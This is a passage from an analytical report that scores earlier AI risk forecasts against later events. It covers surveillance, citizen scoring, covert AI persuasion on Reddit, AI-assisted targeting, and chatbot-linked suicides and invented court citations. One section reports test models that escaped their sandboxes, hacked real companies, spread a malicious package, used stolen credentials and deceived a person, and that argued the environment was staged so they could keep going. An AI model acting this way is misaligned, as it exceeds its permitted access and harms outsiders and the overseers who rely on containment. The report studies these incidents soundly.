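| Surveillance | 2.56 (4=) | 2.53 (5) |
| Self-driving cars | 2.56 (4=) | 2.58 (2) |
| Systems that act against human values | 2.55 (6) | 2.35 (10) |
| Biased hiring | 2.54 (7) | 2.18 (12) |
| Fake and harmful content | 2.53 (8=) | 2.47 (6=) |
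| Bias in criminal justice | 2.53 (8=) | 2.59 (1) |
| Diagnosis of disease | 2.52 (10=) | 2.45 (8) |
| Competition between the US and China | 2.52 (10=) | 1.77 (13) |
| Unemployment | 2.50 (12) | 2.27 (11) |
| Critical system failures | 2.47 (13) | 2.57 (3) |

The researchers' top five problems scored within 0.06 of one another, though the scores at the bottom of the list were further apart. The order also depended on who answered. Those who had studied in Europe gave surveillance an average of 2.81, the highest score in any regional group, while those who had studied in China gave it 2.10. Each figure comes from only a few dozen people, but a sample with more people who had studied in Europe could easily have put surveillance first.

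Four of the researchers' top five were already known harms. Journalists had reported on biased software in American courts in 2016, and self-driving cars, surveillance and violations of data privacy had all caused harm before the survey. The fifth, a critical failure on anything like the scale described to the public, has not happened. The researchers' top five therefore did not correctly forecast any new harm. This doesn't count heavily against the list, because Zhang and colleagues had asked what needed careful management, and a harm already under way is a sensible answer.

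The public's top four do better. Surveillance and data privacy were already known harms. Nobody had firmly documented an AI-assisted cyberattack by June 2018, but that entry has since become a hit. Fake content also counts as a hit because AI propaganda and forged recordings came later, although sexual deepfakes already existed and ordinary false news had been a scandal since 2016.

### The polls against the incident databases

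About half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database involve systems that generate images, voices or video. Among the 13 problems, the closest match to these incidents is fake and harmful content. The public ranked it in the top four when likelihood counted as well as importance. On importance alone, it tied for eighth among the public and sixth among the researchers, so the public's better result came from the extra question about likelihood.

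The public does seem to have judged cyberattacks better. It ranked them second for importance and the researchers ranked them ninth, a gap too large to be due to chance. Reported attacks involving AI have since multiplied. But Americans had been reading about large data thefts for years and could have expected more of them whatever the technology, so they were probably not foreseeing AI agents.

The databases record single events, so gradual job losses and rivalry between two governments could not have scored well in such a comparison. They also rarely record biased hiring, so its small number of incidents does not prove that the researchers were right to rank it twelfth.

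The databases also include many harms that neither group could rank because the pollsters had left them out. No item mentioned fraud, sexual images or conversations with chatbots. Some people may have had fraud in mind when they rated cyberattacks or fake content. The only item that might have covered a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager was the one on systems that act against human values, and its example was a machine physically injuring someone while doing a job.

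## The EU ethics guidelines of 2019: citizen scoring, hidden AI, autonomous weapons and longer-term fears

In 2018 and 2019, pollsters asked people to rate a fixed set of dangers. During the same period, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of 52 advisers, wrote its own list, but its members could not agree on what to include.

The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines are voluntary and mostly concern good practice, such as testing systems and keeping people in charge of them. A short passage near the end covers five "critical concerns": tracking people, AI that passes for a human, citizen scoring, lethal autonomous weapons and longer-term risks.

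### How the experts cut the list

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had published a longer version of this passage four months earlier, in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). The experts admitted that they disagreed about how serious the concerns were, asked readers for advice, and called the part on longer-term risks "highly controversial". According to the European Commission, the group then revised the guidelines in light of more than 500 submissions.

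*No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reconstructs the dispute from interviews with members. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the fashion retailer Zalando, were assigned to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out under all circumstances. Their proposals included research on autonomous weapons, Chinese-style citizen scoring, automatic identification by face recognition, and disguised AI systems. Members from industry then pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. Companies employed 23 of the 52 members and lobby groups another three, while only four members were experts in ethics. In March 2019, Metzinger (2019) told an audience at the European Parliament that no non-negotiable red lines remained.

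The section on longer-term risks shrank for a different reason. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. The group kept a short paragraph without examples and added detail only in a footnote. There, some members named superintelligence and artificial consciousness as possible risks, and many other members called this unrealistic.

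These accounts come mostly from members who lost the argument, and the lobbyist accused of getting the red lines removed declined to comment. But the two published versions of the guidelines do differ as the accounts describe. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger said the result was better than anything in the United States or China, though he called it a compromise he was not proud of.

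Despite the deletion, two of the four red lines, on citizen scoring and face recognition, returned in narrower form as bans in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It covers similar topics to the EU guidelines and is also not binding.

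| Concern | EU expert group | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking people | Identifying people without their consent raises strong legal and ethical concerns | Nobody should use AI for mass surveillance |
| Hidden AI | People should always know whether they are dealing with a machine | People should be able to tell, to refuse and to ask for a human |
| Citizen scoring | General ratings of people's morals endanger their freedom | Nobody should use AI for social scoring |
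| Autonomous weapons | Risk of an arms race and of losing human control | People should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI |
| Longer-term risks | Three examples in the draft, a footnote in the final text | AI could change how people see their own agency |

UNESCO's wording on scoring and surveillance is stricter than the EU group's, and China approved it. UNESCO's member states also asked for research into how long-term interaction with AI affects children psychologically. That request came closer to the later problems with chatbots than anything in the Commission's 2021 list of high-risk uses.

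### Tracking and scoring citizens

Tracking was a known harm by 2019, notably through police surveillance in Xinjiang, but the guidelines also apply to a case that became public later. In January 2020 *The New York Times* revealed that Clearview AI had copied more than three billion photographs from websites to build a face search engine for the police. The people in the pictures had not agreed to this, and the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €30.5 million in 2024.

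Citizen scoring is a harder case, because the example everyone had in mind was largely a misunderstanding. In 2014 the Chinese government announced a "social credit system" that it wanted to build by 2020. Many reports abroad described a single score, calculated by AI, that would decide what each citizen could do. No such national score exists. The name covers a collection of schemes:

- Courts keep a blacklist of people who have not paid debts or obeyed judgments, and airlines and railways refuse to sell them certain tickets. By the end of 2018 this had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy a plane ticket.
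- Some cities tried out points. In Rongcheng, residents started with 1,000, lost five for a traffic fine and could gain 30 for an award such as one for heroism.
- Regulators keep compliance records on businesses. The Mercator Institute for China Studies, a think tank in Berlin, found in 2021 that about three quarters of the policy documents it examined targeted companies and only about a tenth targeted individuals.

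These schemes did harm people. The journalist Liu Hu found in 2017 that he could not book a flight, because a court had blacklisted him after a defamation case. But AI had little to do with the blacklist, which records court decisions, or with the scheme in Rongcheng, where officials and volunteers noted good and bad deeds. In December 2020 the central government told local authorities to stop inventing punishments that had no basis in law.

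A few European authorities planned something similar on a small scale. In 2018 the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe wanted to find children at risk by giving families points, including 3,000 for a parent's mental illness, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dentist's appointment. The plan met strong public criticism and never went into operation. In 2022 Bologna announced an app that would reward residents for recycling or taking the bus, and Italy's data protection authority opened an investigation. Dutch officials did use a system called SyRI, but it looked for fraud and did not rate anyone's character.

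The experts described a general assessment of citizens' "moral personality" on a large scale. Nobody has documented a government doing this with AI in the seven years since, so the entry is a false alarm. Prevention may explain part of this in Europe, where data protection authorities could step in early and the AI Act has banned social scoring by companies and the state since February 2025. It does not explain the absence of such scoring in China, which had the data, the technology and few legal obstacles. Chinese officials seem to have found that a blacklist was enough to make people pay their debts.

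### Hidden AI

By 2019 companies had already passed off software as people. The dating site Ashley Madison used fake female profiles, many of them run by simple programs, to get men to pay for messages. It settled with American regulators in 2016. The EU experts feared greater harm, writing in their draft that people with power over AI could "manipulate humans on an unprecedented scale" unless others knew that they were talking to a machine.

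Researchers at the University of Zurich tested this on people who had not agreed to take part. From November 2024 to March 2025 they ran accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Language models wrote all 1,783 replies, and the researchers checked them before posting. The invented personas included a male rape victim, a counsellor for abused people and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

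For some replies, another model first guessed the member's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts, so that the argument could suit them. The researchers falsely told that model that the members had given informed consent.

Forum members award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that 18% of the personalised replies earned one, compared with about 3% of replies by ordinary members. The draft never went through review, and a delta shows only that someone said they had changed their mind, but a sixfold difference is hard to attribute to chance.

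The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The forum forbade undisclosed AI. The researchers contacted its moderators, who told members about the experiment in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, the university warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

The guidelines' warning about hidden AI therefore proved correct. The direct damage was mild compared with a wrongful arrest, but a small academic team deceived people for months without the forum catching them. Governments and fraudsters could do the same with larger budgets and no ethics committee. The AI Act's rule that chatbots must identify themselves might not have stopped the experiment, even inside the EU, because the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

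### Weapons and the choice of targets

The EU group defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control. It feared an arms race and wars in which human control is "almost entirely relinquished", though it noted that such weapons might spare some civilians.

The best-known possible case of such an attack comes from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces allied with the government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters the year before, and that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not state that a drone had chosen and killed anyone by itself, and the manufacturer denied that the drone could attack without an operator's command. In Ukraine, both sides use drones that steer themselves over the last stretch, when jamming cuts the radio link, but a pilot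 has normally already picked the target.

A fully autonomous killing would be difficult to prove even if one had happened. Armies rarely publish a weapon's records, and a drone's wreckage does not show whether a person or a program chose the target. The lack of proven cases is therefore not evidence that listing autonomous weapons was a false alarm.

AI has had a clearer effect on how targets are chosen before an attack. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name, although they knew the system was wrong in about a tenth of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

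The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, took this much further. *Newsweek* reported in November that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is an average of at least one target every 86 seconds, but many teams worked in parallel, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on a decision.

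One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to press reports based on accounts from American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to the magazine *Outlook India*. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

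Outdated intelligence does not rule out a role for the software. If the school was on the target list because of old information, planners using paper maps might have bombed it too. But if officers skipped a check because they trusted the system, or because the pace left no time for it, the software contributed to the deaths even though it worked as designed. Only the military's records can show which happened.

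The experts were therefore partly right about weapons. The loss of human control they feared has probably occurred to some degree, but through people approving a machine's suggestions faster than they can examine them. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not cover this practice, because a person still formally decides. UNESCO's rule about life-and-death decisions fits it somewhat better.

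### Models that broke into real companies

The 2018 draft gave three examples of longer-term risks: AI with subjective experience, AI that acts on its own moral judgements, and AI that improves itself without supervision. The experts feared that a self-improving system might stop sharing human values "even if its designers carefully implemented them". All three risks seemed very distant to them.

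In the summer of 2026, four companies disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Most of the models were doing a "capture the flag" exercise, which involves breaking into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of information.

- OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment through a software flaw that nobody had known about, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it explained that they had become "hyperfocused" on obtaining the solution to the test.
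- Anthropic found four cases among its own tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data.
- Meta said that one of its models had got online through a "misconfiguration" and exploited a flaw in another company's service, as reported in ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).
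- Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May by guessing passwords and using login details that it found in public. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the model stopped once it recognised the companies as real. A Google executive quoted by Kitson (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, said that it had thought the websites were part of the test.

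The same security company, Irregular, ran the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, and the machines had internet access they should not have had. The cases therefore look more like one repeated containment failure than three separate warnings.

The open connection explains how the models got out, but not why they attacked what they found. The developers' view of the reason changed. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the model's fit with its makers' intentions. Its prompts had told Claude that there was no internet access, so Claude arguably had reason to think that everything it met was simulated.

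On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of this excuse. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used login details stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, the model had noted in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the date on the computers was in 2026.

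To find out whether the model had really been fooled, the researchers reran it from points midway through the episode and changed what it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the earlier events, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise.

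Anthropic obviously stands to benefit from the milder half of that verdict, though it also corrected its earlier account in a way that made the company look worse. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate with access to the transcripts and to staff. In July's account, an internal research model had stopped by itself, but its behaviour looked less reassuring in September. When the researchers reran that episode, the model kept attacking most of the time.

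A faulty connection cannot explain the case from Britain's AI Security Institute, whose testers had given the models internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms this for Claude Mythos 5. ABC News reports that one agent invented online identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. This is the kind of hidden AI that the EU group had warned about, except that no human had decided to deceive anyone.

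How well this matches the fear of 2019 depends on whether one scores the final guidelines or the draft. The final guidelines mentioned only unspecified long-term concerns and "black swans", the experts' term for rare and unforeseen events with large effects. Almost any surprise would fit that description, so they earn no credit. The draft was specific enough to score, and it was partly right. Models acted against their makers' wishes and harmed outsiders, which is the core of what Metzinger's side had wanted to keep in the text. But none of them had rewritten itself or, on the developers' evidence, acquired aims of its own. They did what the exercise asked and ignored signs that they should stop.

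The experts came closer to anticipating later harms in the draft's passage on human oversight, which nobody seems to have disputed. They wrote that the more autonomy a system has, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. Anthropic's models worked on their tasks for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch, and for months nobody noticed that they could reach the internet.

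## Warnings about language models, 2019 to 2021, and the harms of chatbots

The polls of 2018 and 2019 did not ask about conversations with chatbots, and the EU's expert group worried mainly that people would mistake a chatbot for a human. Meanwhile, a few research groups were studying *language models*, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Today's chatbots run on such models, and some of the researchers' warnings closely describe the harms that chatbots later caused.

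### What the researchers expected

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abusive posts. It published the full model nine months later. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to allow time for testing and for society to adapt.

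OpenAI's report on the delay, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), is mostly about people who would misuse the model on purpose, from curious amateurs to state-backed hackers. OpenAI had monitored forums where such people meet and found some talk of misuse but almost no plans. The report lists chatbots as a beneficial use, under entertainment. Solaiman and her co-authors expected that an easy-to-use public interface might one day enable unskilled people to do harm, though they could not predict when. ChatGPT provided such an interface in November 2022, and AI-written propaganda and personalised scams followed.

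One experiment in the report is also relevant when no one has bad intentions. Researchers at Cornell University asked participants to judge news stories that GPT-2 had written. Many who noticed errors explained them away and still found the story credible because it sounded plausible.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, March 2021) gave a reason for this. People understand each other by guessing what a speaker means, and they do the same with any fluent text, even if a program assembled it from patterns without intending anything. They may therefore trust statements that nobody is accountable for. Most of the paper's examples concerned prejudice, extremist recruitment and faulty translation rather than private conversations, but it also called work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development". According to Bender's later blog post,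 *Stochastic Parrots*, she and her co-authors wrote the paper in September and October 2020, when few people used language models to produce text.

The most detailed list came out in December 2021, when Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, described 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated", which makes the list unusually easy to score. Five of the risks directly concern chatbots.

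| Risk | Label | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| People trust a human-like chatbot too much | Anticipated | An anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the chatbot claims to be a qualified therapist |
| A chatbot gives true but dangerous information | Anticipated | A user asks about suicide methods and gets an answer instead of a helpline |
| A chatbot gives false information about medicine or law | Observed | It blames the symptoms of an aneurysm on a hangover |
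| A chatbot leads people to act unethically or illegally | Observed | It cites an invented study to recommend violence to a quarrelling couple |
| A company exploits what people confide | Anticipated | A chatbot answers a question about dinner by asking about the user's mood |

The paper gives two reasons why these harms would be hard to prevent. Weidinger and her co-authors cited a 2012 study in which people responded socially to human-like chatbots even though they knew they were not talking to a person. They also argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it and stop checking its answers.

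The predictions had precedents. In the 1960s people confided in ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, which alarmed its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum. In 2020 a group of medical practitioners tested a chatbot built on GPT-3, a later OpenAI model. Posing as a patient, they asked whether they should kill themselves, and the chatbot answered "I think you should." No real patient was involved, so the harm was still a prediction. The paper's passage on trust also understated how serious such harm could be, since the psychological harm it named was disappointment, though the passage on dangerous information did mention self-harm.

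### How general-purpose AI entered the AI Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal required chatbots only to disclose that they were machines, although the 2012 study suggested that people respond socially to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine. The proposal had no rule for *general-purpose AI*, meaning models that can do many tasks and have no single intended purpose.

The governments first responded to the gap by exempting these systems. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text of 29 November 2021, gave general-purpose AI its own article. The article stated that such systems had no intended purpose under the Act, so selling or using one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. This followed from the Act's reliance on intended purpose, which ALLAI also criticised.

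Over the next two years the negotiators reversed this position:

- **May 2022.** France, which then chaired the Council, proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could be used for high-risk purposes.
- **December 2022.** The governments adopted a version of this idea but left the details to a later decision by the Commission. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier.
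- **June 2023.** The Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models", the large models on which companies build other products.
- **November 2023.** France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for these models and suggested codes of conduct instead.
- **December 2023.** Negotiators agreed on binding rules in two tiers.

Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models that could cause very large-scale harm have further duties, including safety tests and reports of serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

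Legislators knew about ChatGPT when they agreed most of these rules, so they are not evidence of foresight. The rules also barely cover conversations with chatbots. A voluntary code that helps companies comply lists four large-scale risks to assess, of which "harmful manipulation" is the most relevant, but it does not prescribe what a chatbot should do when a user talks about suicide.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

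An early case occurred in the month Weidinger's group published its list. On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion on the app Replika, which had responded encouragingly to his plan. In March 2023, the widow of a Belgian man said he had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai.

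The case that made the issue widely known concerned Character.AI, where users talk to fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, an app company's survey of court records, describes this as the only substantive ruling so far. The defendants had argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but Conway was "not prepared to hold" this at that stage. She also held that the app could count as a product, like a car with faulty brakes, if the harm came from its design rather than from ideas expressed in it. Garcia had alleged, for example, that the app did not verify users' ages. Conway assumed the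 allegations were true in order to decide whether the case could continue, and did not find that they were.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia's case ended in October without a trial. The company had filed for bankruptcy three days earlier, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. It now wants to sell its app and data, including users' private conversations, for $32 million, according to Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026).

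OpenAI faces a growing number of lawsuits over ChatGPT.

| Plaintiffs | Filed | Main allegation | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents of Adam Raine, 16 | August 2025 | ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from telling his parents | Pending |
| Seven plaintiffs, four of them over deaths | November 2025 | ChatGPT encouraged suicide or delusions | No verdict |
| State of Florida | June 2026 | Breaches of consumer protection law | No ruling by late October |
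| Eight other states | October 2026 | Breaches of consumer protection law | No ruling by late October |
| Three plaintiffs, one over the death of a 15-year-old | October 2026 | Negligence and harm to mental health | Just filed |

Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states sued separately on the same day, with the same lawyers and many identical passages, so their complaints are closer to one argument made eight times than to eight independent judgements. The account of the suit over the 15-year-old comes from Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs and describes only their side. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers another case, in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death.

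Moen found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. This does not clear the companies, because settlements leave liability undecided and most of the other cases are recent.

### What is established and what is not

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a person in crisis talked to a chatbot, that the chatbot responded badly, and that the person would otherwise have lived. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

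Many people in crisis talk to chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups may overlap, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure.

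The figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. About 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are considering it.

There is also good evidence that chatbots sometimes respond badly. In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations about self-harm, the October 2025 version of its model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous version. The tests used hard cases on purpose, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. But OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken over long conversations, and the users in the lawsuits had often talked to a chatbot for months.

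The usual safety checks also miss harms that develop over long conversations, because they assess one message at a time. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* makes this point about companion apps, where a user can become dependent over several weeks without any single reply breaking a rule. The researchers attributed 146 of their 1,331 incidents involving children mainly to excessive reliance on a system or misleadingly human-like design. Self-harm was the main individual harm in 69 incidents. They made no causal claims, and their coders agreed only moderately on what had gone wrong in each case.

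It is much harder to establish whether a particular death would have happened without the chatbot, because the transcripts record only the conversation. People who are already lonely or depressed may be more likely to seek out a companion, so chatbot use and suicide could be linked even if chatbots had no effect. In the Raine case, OpenAI argued that Adam had shown signs of risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents replied, in effect, that it had also helped him plan his suicide, and these claims can both be true.

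Experiments have not settled the matter. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much they used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. An experiment with suicide as the outcome would be unethical.

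Some users benefit from chatbots. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These students were all current users who had volunteered the information, and the survey could not include anyone who had died because of the app. Nobody has a fair estimate of the overall effect, which would have to count both groups.

Surveys do show how many young people are exposed. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. About a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends. In another American survey that year, 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and over 90% of them had found it helpful. The advice may well have been good, but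 people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them, so these ratings are weak evidence that the advice was safe.

### Invented court cases and bad medical advice

The causal chain is much shorter when a lawyer cites a case that does not exist. In 2023, two New York lawyers in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca submitted a brief that cited six decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

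Language models invent court cases for the reason Weidinger's group had given for false statements in general. They produce likely text, and a likely-looking citation may not refer to a real case. The errors are hard to spot because a chatbot gives the invented case plausible parties, a court and a date. In 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim that cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist.

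Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of rulings in which a court found that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained more than 700 rulings by the end of 2025 and has kept growing since. Many of the offenders represented themselves and had no training in checking citations. The database omits inventions that nobody noticed, so the true number is higher. But the count may also be rising because judges and opponents are checking more carefully.

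The evidence on medical advice is between that on the court cases and that on the suicides in strength. In 2025 American doctors described a 60-year-old man who spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. After consulting ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet, he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT a similar question, it suggested bromide.

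Lawsuits contain more serious claims. A Florida pastor blames ChatGPT's advice for a delay in treatment that ended in a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A court can compare such advice with medical guidelines, which makes causation easier to examine than in a suicide.

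### How the warnings score

| Warning | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People use language models for fake news and impersonation (2019) | State propaganda and personalised scams from 2023 | Hit |
| Readers trust fluent text that nobody stands behind (March 2021) | Invented court cases | Hit |
| People rely too much on human-like chatbots (December 2021) | Unsafe use by people in crisis, with deaths alleged | Hit |
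| False information about medicine or law does material harm (December 2021) | Fines for lawyers, bromide poisoning | Hit |
| True but dangerous information contributes to self-harm (December 2021) | Alleged in the Raine case | Undecided |
| Companies exploit what people confide (December 2021) | Planned sale of Character.AI's conversations | Partial hit |

The entry on excessive trust counts as correct even if no court ever blames a chatbot for a death, because it predicted unsafe use, and OpenAI's own tests and the companies' transcripts support that prediction. The sale of conversations was only partly anticipated. Weidinger's group feared that chatbots would steer people into revealing secrets, but Character.AI's users confided freely, and the company then ran out of money.

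These are good results, but broad wording helped. "False information" covers almost any mistake a chatbot can make, and a list of 21 risks leaves little out. In a later study, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues coded 499 incidents using categories from earlier lists, including one by Weidinger's team, and had to add only one harm missing from all of them. But some of those lists appeared after ChatGPT, so this mostly shows that researchers had named nearly all of the harms by then.

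In most of the study's 499 incidents, unlike the suicides, the harm fell on someone other than the person using the AI, often because the user meant to do harm. By number of incidents, OpenAI's focus on malicious users in 2019 was reasonable. But it left out people who would harm themselves, and those cases include some of the worst individual outcomes.

### Why Annex III does not fit a chatbot

Annex III classifies AI systems by the purpose their provider states, and none of its eight areas covers companionship for lonely people. An AI system sold as a friend is therefore not on the list, however many teenagers use it.

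A general assistant such as ChatGPT falls outside the high-risk category for a different reason. Its provider offers it for almost everything and can forbid sensitive uses in its terms. If another company turns the model into a recruitment tool, that company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. But if a 16-year-old starts using the assistant as a therapist, nobody has put a new product on the market, so the classification stays the same.

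Some entries come close without applying:

- **Emotion recognition** counts only if the system infers feelings from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A chatbot that detects sadness in somebody's tone of voice could be high-risk, while one that detects it in typed messages is not.
- **Justice** covers systems that help judges to research and apply the law. A lawyer who uses the same model to write a brief is outside the entry, and most of the invented citations came from lawyers and litigants.
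- **Essential services** covers decisions about who can get a benefit or a loan and the triage of emergency patients, but not advice to someone who has not called an ambulance.

The Commission could not easily add companion chatbots to the list, because it can add new uses only within the eight existing areas, and companionship belongs to none of them. In its 2026 review of the list, it decided to keep monitoring these chatbots. Covering them would probably require a new law, as the ban on sexual deepfakes did.

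### The new rules in California and New York

Two American states wrote laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's applied from 5 November 2025 and California's from 1 January 2026.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots | Those designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship | Those capable of meeting a user's social needs over several conversations |
| Suicide and self-harm | The operator must have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services | Similar, and the operator must publish the protocol |
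| Notice that it is not human | At the start and at least every three hours | If a reasonable person could be misled |
| Extra rules for minors | None | A reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit content |
| Enforcement | The state can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

Both laws define what they cover by the relationship between the user and the chatbot rather than by a list of sectors. California's test is broader than New York's because it depends on what a chatbot can do rather than what its maker designed it to do. California exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, but its law would probably cover a general assistant that remembers its users and talks about their feelings. Under New York's wording, the maker of such an assistant could more easily argue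 that it was designed as an assistant rather than a friend.

The notices have the same weakness as the EU's, though a reminder might interrupt a long session. The suicide protocols address the harm more directly, but neither law sets a minimum success rate, and a protocol that only displays a helpline number might satisfy the wording. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which should produce some of the data that researchers lack.

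California's rules for minors also apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor, which gives operators a reason not to find out. On the day he signed the law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or other dangers. He argued that it might amount to a total ban on minors using these products. Character.AI introduced a similar restriction the following month, barring under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

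## What the lists missed in common and what they feared in vain

Before ChatGPT, only language model researchers had warned about vulnerable people confiding in chatbots. The table scores seven lists against the same twelve harms and shows how often a warning appeared in only one or two lists.

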